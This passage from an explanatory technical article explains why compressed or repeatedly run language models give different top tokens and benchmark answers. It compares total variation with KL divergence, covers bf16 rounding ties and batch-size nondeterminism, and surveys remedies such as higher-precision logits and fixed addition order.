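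Chen and colleagues also asked why the disagreement isn't larger. Rounding changes the weights by about 9.5%, and each of a model's dozens of layers could add to the error. They rounded a version of Qwen3-32B with random, untrained weights in the same way, and its internal error at the last layer was 5.5 times as large as the trained model's. In the trained model, the error a layer adds tends to oppose the error it receives, so the two partly cancel. When the researchers removed this opposition in the middle layers, the final relative error almost tripled.

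The last step of the computation weakens the error further. The model ends with a long list of numbers, a vector $h$, and each token $k$ in the vocabulary has its own vector $w_k$. The logit depends on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle $\theta_k$ between them:

$$z_k = \lVert w_k \rVert \, \lVert h \rVert \cos\theta_k$$

Quantization rotated $h$ by 12.5 degrees on average but changed its angle to a typical token's vector by only 0.16 degrees. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any particular vector, so rotating $h$ in a random direction hardly changes its angle to that vector.

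The theory also predicts that the relative change in a logit grows with $\tan\theta_k$. High-ranked tokens tend to have smaller angles, so their logits change less in relative terms, and measurements on several models confirm this. But whether two tokens swap ranks depends on the absolute shifts in their logits, which the same formulas predict will grow mainly with $\sin\theta_k$. Between 60 and 80 degrees, the tangent rises from 1.73 to 5.67, while the sine rises only from 0.87 to 0.98. High-ranked tokens therefore differ much less from other tokens in absolute shift than in relative change, which fits the finding that about one top token in ten still changes.

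### Total variation, KL divergence and the margin

Researchers who compare a compressed model with its original often report how far the probabilities have moved. Let $p$ be the original model's probabilities for the next token and $q$ the altered model's. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{v} |p(v) - q(v)|$$

The probabilities in $p$ and $q$ both add up to 1, so whatever some tokens lose, others gain. Total variation is the amount that moves. KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) instead averages the change in log-probability, weighted by the original probabilities:

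$$\text{KL} = \sum_{v} p(v) \log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

It is 0 if nothing changes and has no upper limit. Both measures can be calculated for the invented question. In the original model, the probabilities are 0.40 for "The", 0.25 for C and 0.20 for A.

| Altered version | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| C falls to 0.22, A rises to 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.004 | Still "The" |
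| "The" falls to 0.27, C rises to 0.35, other tokens gain 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.048 | C |

Total variation sets a limit on swaps. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves that the top token can change only if the total variation at that position is at least half the margin in probability. Suppose $i$ is the top token in the original and $j$ is the top token in the altered model, so that $q(j) \geq q(i)$. Then

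$$p(i) - p(j) \;\leq\; \big[p(i) - q(i)\big] + \big[q(j) - p(j)\big]$$

because the right side equals the left side plus $q(j) - q(i)$, which is not negative. The first bracket is what $i$ loses and the second is what $j$ gains. Neither can exceed the total amount that moves, so the right side is at most twice the total variation. The left side is at least the margin $\delta$ between the original's top two tokens. Therefore

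$$\text{TV} \geq \frac{\delta}{2}$$

In the example, "The" leads C by 0.15, so the top token can't change unless the total variation reaches 0.075. The first altered version has a total variation of 0.03, so it could not have changed the top token. The proof works for any two tokens, so it also covers letter scoring. C leads A by 0.05, so a total variation of 0.025 is enough for them to swap.

A total variation large enough to change the top token does not always change it. Moving 0.13 from C to "The" gives the same total variation as the second altered version, but "The" stays first.

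### Top-token changes in 802 altered copies

The proof gives a minimum for a single position. To measure how many top tokens change in practice, Felicio made 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Some copies had rounded weights, some had weights or whole layers removed, and others had random noise added. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and recorded at every position whether their most probable next tokens differed.

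The paper's flip rate is the share of all positions in running text where the top token in the whole vocabulary changes. It does not measure flips on benchmark questions or take correct answers into account.

The share of changed top tokens was close to the average total variation. The ratio between them had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. A copy with an average total variation of 0.05 should therefore change the top token at about 5% of positions, whatever the compression method.

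Nothing in the proof requires this. For the average over a text, it gives a weaker limit:

$$\text{share of changes} \;\leq\; F(h) + \frac{2\,\text{TV}}{h}$$

Here $F(h)$ is the share of positions with a margin below $h$, for any $h$. All of those positions might change, and each of the others needs a total variation of at least $h/2$ to change. If 5% of positions have a margin below 0.1 and the average total variation is 0.01, the formula gives a limit of 25% of positions. In real quantized copies, the share of positions that changed was typically 16% of the limit.

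A simplified case shows why the ratio is close to 1. Suppose only two tokens compete at each position, and let $g$ be the gap between their log-probabilities. The leading token has the probability $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. Suppose too that gaps of all sizes up to several units are equally common, with density $\rho$, and that compression moves each gap by a small amount $d$, up or down with equal chance. The top token changes where the gap is below $d$ and the move is downward, which is a share $\rho d/2$ of positions. The total variation at a position is the change in the leading token's probability, about $\sigma(g)(1-\sigma(g))\,d$. Its average over the text is

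$$\rho d \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,(1-\sigma(g))\,dg = \rho d\,\big[\sigma(\infty) - \sigma(0)\big] = \frac{\rho d}{2}$$

The two quantities are equal, so the ratio is 1. In real text, however, small gaps are more common than large ones, which raises the ratio, and tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers it. Felicio found that the two effects largely offset each other.

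KL divergence is harder to interpret. Halving a disturbance roughly halves total variation and the share of changed tokens, but it cuts KL divergence to about a quarter. Top-token changes therefore grow roughly with the square root of KL divergence. For example, some Gemma 3 models that Google trained for 4-bit use had 29 to 57% of the KL divergence that ordinary quantization caused, but 55 to 77% as many top-token changes, so the improvement looks larger in KL divergence.

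The square root of the KL divergence must also be multiplied by a factor, which ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 depending on the model and the text. At a KL divergence of 0.01, that gives changes at 1.3% to 5.7% of positions. Most of the variation comes from averaging the divergence over the text before taking the root. Suppose two texts of 100 positions both have an average KL divergence of 0.01. In the first, every position has 0.01, so the average square root is 0.1. In the second, four positions have 0.25 each and the rest have 0, so the average square root is 0.02, and the text would have about a fifth as many changes. Mathematics solutions resemble the second text because most of their tokens are nearly certain, while ordinary prose spreads the divergence more evenly.

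The measurements by Chen and colleagues on Qwen3-32B, which were independent of this study, show the same dependence on the text.

| Text | KL divergence | Top-token changes | Changes divided by the square root of KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.045 | 10.7% | 0.50 |
| Wikipedia articles | 0.090 | 12.7% | 0.42 |
| GSM8K solutions | 0.079 | 8.3% | 0.30 |

The GSM8K solutions had a higher KL divergence than the web pages but fewer changed tokens. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose change rates differed by at least 10%. KL divergence ranked the two copies in the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs when the model and text were the same, and in 10.8% when the models and texts could differ. Total variation got 1.3% wrong in the latter case. Comparing KL divergences from different papers is therefore a poor way to tell which method changes fewer tokens.

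Felicio wrote down the predictions before testing the ratio on new material. On computer code, the median ratio was between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models, while three predictions about KL divergence each failed for at least half of the models. Among three models outside the original set, the lowest ratio was 0.91, for Mistral-Nemo on code. The results apply to weights of about 3 to 8 bits. At 2 bits, 94 to 100% of the top tokens changed.

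### What a changed answer costs

Most top-token changes seem harmless. If each top token had an independent 8.3% chance of changing, only about one 100-token reply in 6,000 would contain no change. Changes tend to cluster, so the true share is higher, but many long replies must still differ somewhere. Yet quantized models often score about as well as their originals on GSM8K, where replies run to hundreds of tokens, so many changes must swap one acceptable word for another.

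The number of changes doesn't show which ones matter. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL divergence on GSM8K text, 0.10, and changed nearly the same share of top tokens. Accuracy fell 33.3 points with magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, and rose 4.8 points with Wanda, which also considers the size of the inputs each weight multiplies. The paper gives no reason for the difference. Perhaps magnitude pruning did more damage to the tokens that carry the calculation, but neither measure could detect that, since both track only how far the probabilities moved.

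Dutta and colleagues tested whether quantization worsens free-form writing. They had GPT-4 grade replies out of ten on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Llama 2 70B Chat's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 under the 4-bit bitsandbytes scheme. They also read replies themselves and found, for example, that the 4-bit version did not open a story with the sentence the user requested.

Flips are an imperfect guide to changes in these grades. The 8-bit GPTQ version of the same model flipped on only 0.26% of MMLU questions, but its grade fell to 7.23, half the drop of the 4-bit version. Llama 2 13B Chat improved from 6.52 to 6.81 under the 4-bit scheme, which the researchers attribute to noise in GPT-4's grading. The same noise may explain some of the drops. The researchers describe flips as a warning that a model's behaviour has changed, which may or may not cause visible damage.

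Quantization can also hurt a model more on some tasks than on others. Verma compared Qwen3-14B with a 4-bit AWQ version on three tests. The third, HumanEval, asks the model to write short programs.

| Test | Original | 4-bit AWQ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (1,000 questions) | 76.90% | 76.20% | −0.70 |
| GSM8K (1,319 problems) | 94.31% | 94.92% | +0.61 |
| HumanEval (164 problems) | 87.80% | 84.76% | −3.04 |

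A developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the drop in programming, but that drop was five problems and could plausibly be due to chance. Even if the quantized model lost five problems and gained none, five coin tosses would all land the same way about once in 16 tries. The pattern did not recur on Mistral-7B, whose AWQ version scored higher than the original on all three tests, by 4.9, 2.6 and 3.0 points. Verma treats those gains as noise and concludes that a developer should test each quantized model on the tasks it will perform, and report how many items changed in each direction along with the difference in scores.

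Quantization can make a reasoning model abandon correct answers more often. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) sorted the errors of a small DeepSeek model on 500 mathematics problems. In 19 of them, the model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it after expressing doubt or starting a new line of reasoning. Rounding the weights to 3 bits with GPTQ raised that number to 39. The paper also found that quantization changes the probabilities most where the original model was already uncertain, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Words that express hesitation often occur at these positions, so a different word there can change the direction of the reasoning.

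For some uses, any change in the top token is a problem, even if the new token is just as good. In speculative decoding, a small or compressed model drafts several tokens ahead and the full model checks them. With greedy decoding, the full model accepts a drafted token only if it matches the full model's top choice, so each disagreement wastes computation. In tests on mathematics and code, Felicio predicted the share of accepted tokens from total variation with an average error of 1.1 to 2.4%. Predictions from KL divergence had errors of 2.5 to 5.1% on mathematics and about 20% on code.

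Quantization can also shrink a margin without changing the answer. *Before the Flip* (Saha, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, on 9,000 yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. The 4-bit version changed only 265 answers, and its accuracy was 85.9%, against 86.1% for the 8-bit version. The paper also compared the shift in the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores under quantization with the shift when a fixed, uninformative input replaced the picture.

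On average, quantizing to 4 bits moved the gap 7.6% of the way to its value without the picture, and quantizing to 8 bits moved it 0.9%. If "yes" leads by 2.0 with the picture and trails by 3.0 without it, moving 7.6% of the way reduces the lead to 1.62, and the model still answers "yes".

This doesn't prove that the quantized model relies less on the picture. When Saha and colleagues used a plain grey image as the uninformative input, the shift mostly went the other way. The changed answers matched the answer without the picture 42.6% of the time, the same rate as in a shuffled comparison.

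A change in the test setup can flip as many answers as quantization. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) ran one model on 400 MMLU questions with and without its chat template. Without the template, 51 wrong answers became right and 33 right answers became wrong, so the score rose by 18 questions, or 4.5 points, although 84 results had changed. That was 1.055 times the paper's reference figure for the effect of swapping in a quantized version. If a developer tests a quantized model without the template and compares its score with a published score for the original model with the template, the comparison mixes the two effects, and a small difference between the scores can hide both.

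## One model run twice: ties, rounding and batch size

Quantization changes a model's weights, so a few changed answers are expected. Answers can also change when the weights, prompt and scoring rule stay the same, even under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice. The cause is rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change which of two candidates ranks first when their scores are nearly equal.

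### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores only a limited number of significant digits and rounds after every addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1000, 4 and 4. From left to right, 1000 + 4 is 1004, which it rounds to 1000, and adding the second 4 gives 1000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then 1008, which it rounds to 1010.

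Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most language models, keep more digits, but every logit comes out of a long series of such sums. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that one GPU multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time. The post rejects the common explanation that a language model's results vary because a GPU's many cores finish in random order.

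The post instead attributes the difference to batch size, the number of prompts a GPU processes together. In a large batch, each core can do whole sums. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum between cores and adds the partial results. In the example, one core gets 1000, but two cores get 1010 when one holds 1000 and the other adds 4 + 4.

On a company's server, the batch size depends on how many other people are sending prompts at that moment. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

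### Exact ties

Most language models run in bf16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits. It rounds logits between 8 and 16 to multiples of 0.0625, those between 16 and 32 to multiples of 0.125, and those between 32 and 64 to multiples of 0.25. Two logits that should differ by less than this spacing often round to the same value. Felicio found an exact tie between the top two tokens at 0.15% to 6.21% of greedy decoding steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16%.

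Suppose the correct answer is C, and exact arithmetic would give C a logit of 20.05 and B 19.95. If a low-precision format rounds both to 20.0, C and B tie, and converting the logits to a more precise format afterwards does not break the tie.

The code then decides which letter wins. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, report that PyTorch, the software library most models run on, picks the tied token with the lowest number in the vocabulary. NumPy, a Python library that scoring programs often use, has a similar rule, and its `argmax` function returns the first of several equal maxima. A minimal letter-scoring program might look like this:

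```python
scores = [17.0, 20.0, 20.0, 16.5]      # A, B, C, D
answer = "ABCD"[numpy.argmax(scores)]  # "B"
```

The program picks B and marks the question wrong. A program like this always chooses A when A is tied for the top score, and never chooses D in a tie. This adds a small preference for early letters to any letter preference the model already has. Under greedy decoding, the choice depends on the token IDs instead, which may not be in alphabetical order when the tokens include a leading space.

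A fixed tie-breaking rule gives the same answer every time the same tie occurs, but a tiny change in a logit can remove the tie. If a different batch size raises C's logit from 20.05 to 20.07, it rounds to 20.125 and C wins.

If answer letters tied as often as tokens in Felicio's median case, the tie rule would determine the model's answer to about 163 of MMLU's 14,042 questions. Felicio measured running text, though, so the rate for letters could be quite different. The rule affects the score only when one of the tied letters is correct.

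LMDeploy, one of the programs Pape and colleagues tested, has no fixed rule for breaking ties. It searches for the top token in parallel and takes whichever tied token the hardware returns. When they changed it to follow PyTorch's rule, a small DeepSeek reasoning model scored 3.54 points lower on GPQA Diamond, with seven fewer correct answers out of 198. In other settings the change made little or no difference.

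### Different chips

In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran three models on three types of NVIDIA GPU, with the same software and greedy decoding. On GPQA Diamond, the written reply differed between at least two GPU types on 30.8% of the questions for Llama-3.2-3B, 99.5% for Qwen3-4B and 100% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model. They don't report how often the chosen option changed.

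Even on a single GPU, 12% to 20% of the GPQA replies differed between runs with different random seeds. A seed should have no effect under greedy decoding, and Cooper and colleagues attribute these differences to how the software batched the questions.

They also found a source of differences that can be mistaken for a hardware effect. The chat template for Llama 3.2 puts the current date in the prompt, so test runs before and after midnight had different prompts. This alone could produce differences on up to 37.6% of the prompts.

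### Different inference engines

An inference engine is a program that loads a model's weights and runs the model. Pape and colleagues ran five models on five popular engines and on Hugging Face's transformers library, which served as the reference. They used one type of GPU and greedy decoding, and ran one prompt at a time. The table gives each model's lowest and highest GPQA scores among the six programs. One question is worth about 0.5 points.

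| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 34.81% | 38.89% | 4.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.22% | 25.76% | 3.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.15% | 45.45% | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | 27.27% | 35.86% | 8.59 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 69.28% | 72.73% | 3.45 |

The Llama row is not very informative, because its scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing. The DeepSeek gap means at least 17 verdicts differed between two engines. Engine choice also reversed a ranking. Qwen3 4B scored 2.5 points above the DeepSeek model on the reference library and 0.5 points below it on LMDeploy.

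Rounding caused only part of this. Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer, added an extra token at the start of the prompt and by default penalised words that had already appeared. Removing the extra token raised Llama 3.1 8B's GPQA score by 4.55 points. On GSM8K, the DeepSeek model scored 61.9% on Ollama and 78.5% on the reference library. Switching off the penalty raised its Ollama score by 11.7 points.

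With those settings aligned, smaller differences remained. One source is prefix caching, where an engine saves its work on text that several prompts share and reuses it. This means processing a prompt in pieces, which changes the order in which numbers are added. Switching caching off raised the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.54 points on Ollama and lowered it by 0.51 points on another engine, llama.cpp. Pape and colleagues found no numerical optimisation that consistently raised or lowered scores.

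### One letter or a thousand tokens

Letter scoring reads one position in the text, while a written answer can change at every token. Cooper and colleagues give a formula for the difference. A shift larger than the margin changes the token only if it goes in the right direction, which happens half the time. If $p$ is the chance of this at one position, the chance that a reply of $L$ tokens changes somewhere is:

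$$1 - (1 - p)^L$$

In their tests, about 1% of positions had a margin below 0.1 in log-probability, and moving to another type of GPU typically shifted the margin by 0.063. That makes $p$, the chance that a single token changes, roughly 0.3%. The predicted chance that a reply changes is then 3% for 10 tokens, 59% for 300 and 95% for 1,000. The formula treats positions as independent, and its predictions were typically about 1.5 times the measured rates.

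The 0.3% rate is probably too low for letter scoring. Many tokens in ordinary text, such as the second half of a word, are nearly certain, but the margin between answer letters is often small. The experiments in this section all used written answers, so the rate for letters remains an estimate. Answer-text scoring adds up log-probabilities from several positions, so exact ties should be rare, but rounding can still reverse the order of two options with nearly equal scores.

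But replies often reach the same answer even when their text changes. Verma compared replies with prefix caching on and off, using five sets of 200 GSM8K problems. These problems have numerical answers, so the results don't transfer directly to multiple choice. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Texts that changed | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy (points) | Wrong to right |
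|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | −0.1 | 1.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | +0.9 | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 0.0 | 1.1% |

Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's outputs changed, but only 2.9% of its verdicts flipped, and the flips almost cancelled out. Verma also switched between two versions of the code that computes attention. This changed 55.1% of Qwen3-8B's outputs on 256 problems, while reruns with the same code changed under 1%. Accuracy was 90.2% with one version and 92.6% with the other, a gap of six problems, which is too small to show that either is better.

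The closest evidence for multiple choice comes from Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They sent the same questions to hosted models ten times, with the randomness setting at zero and five solved examples in the MMLU prompts. The table shows the results for GPT-4o, and its last column is the share of questions the model got right in some runs and wrong in others.

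| MMLU subject | Questions | Same text in all ten runs | Same option in all ten runs | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public relations | 110 | 37.3% | 92.7% | 6.4% |
| High school European history | 165 | 9.1% | 81.2% | 17.0% |
| Professional accounting | 282 | 4.6% | 66.7% | 31.2% |
| College mathematics | 100 | 0.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% |

The chosen option varied much less between runs than the text did, but on college mathematics it still changed for half the questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, chose the same option in all ten runs on 87% to 95% of the questions in these subjects. Agreement was lower where replies were longer, as the formula predicts.

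An answer has more chances to change over ten runs than over two, so these rates look worse than those from a single repeat. The researchers did not control the servers that ran the models and could only guess at the causes of the changes. Llama-3-8B gave identical results when they ran it on their own GPUs without any speed optimisations.

Differences between runs affect long chains of reasoning the most. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested mathematics and programming problems under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With bf16, more than 90% of a DeepSeek reasoning model's replies to one set of 500 mathematics problems changed somewhere across these combinations, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was 1.0 percentage point. On a competition with 30 problems, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, or nearly three problems.

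### Remedies and their cost

The remedy for exact ties that uses the fewest extra resources is to compute only the final logits in 32-bit precision, as Felicio did before analysing margins. In the example, C would keep its lead of 0.10. Cooper and colleagues calculate that storing the weights for this step in 32 bits takes about 1 GiB of extra memory for a model with 8 billion parameters and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. The remedy does not remove rounding differences from the earlier layers.

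Running the whole model in 32 bits reduced the share of changed replies from over 90% to 2.2% in Yuan and colleagues' test on the 500 mathematics problems, but it doubled both memory use and running time. Their compromise, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full 32-bit precision and kept the share of changed replies below 3.4%.

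More precision makes changes rarer without ruling them out. Cooper and colleagues found that the share of positions at risk falls in proportion to the rounding error, so ten times the precision means about a tenth as many changes. They therefore also fixed the order of the additions. Their program, ReproFuse, gives bit-for-bit identical results in a model's linear layers on all three GPU types, and ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. It does not change the attention code, and one model still produced a different text on one of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, where two tokens had tied exactly on one GPU, even in 32 bits. The final answer was the same.

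Thinking Machines Lab's fix keeps the order of additions the same for every batch size. With it, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The fix slowed a test job from 26 seconds to 55, later reduced to 42 by an improvement to the attention code. It doesn't guarantee the same result on a different type of GPU. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar mode for the SGLang engine.

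A tester who can't change the engine can still fix the batch size and the order of the questions, and switch off prefix caching. Switching off caching can slow the test, though. Caching made one of Verma's workloads 1.74 times as fast, and it also helps on MMLU with five solved examples, because every question in a subject starts with the same text. Verma warns that even a fixed batch size doesn't guarantee identical results, since other parts of the engine can still vary.

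With a closed model, the only option is to repeat the test and report the spread, and ten runs cost ten times as much as one. Repeats on a single engine can also understate how much scores vary. Pape and colleagues found that most of their GPQA scores were identical in all twelve runs on the same engine, but scores differed by several points between engines.
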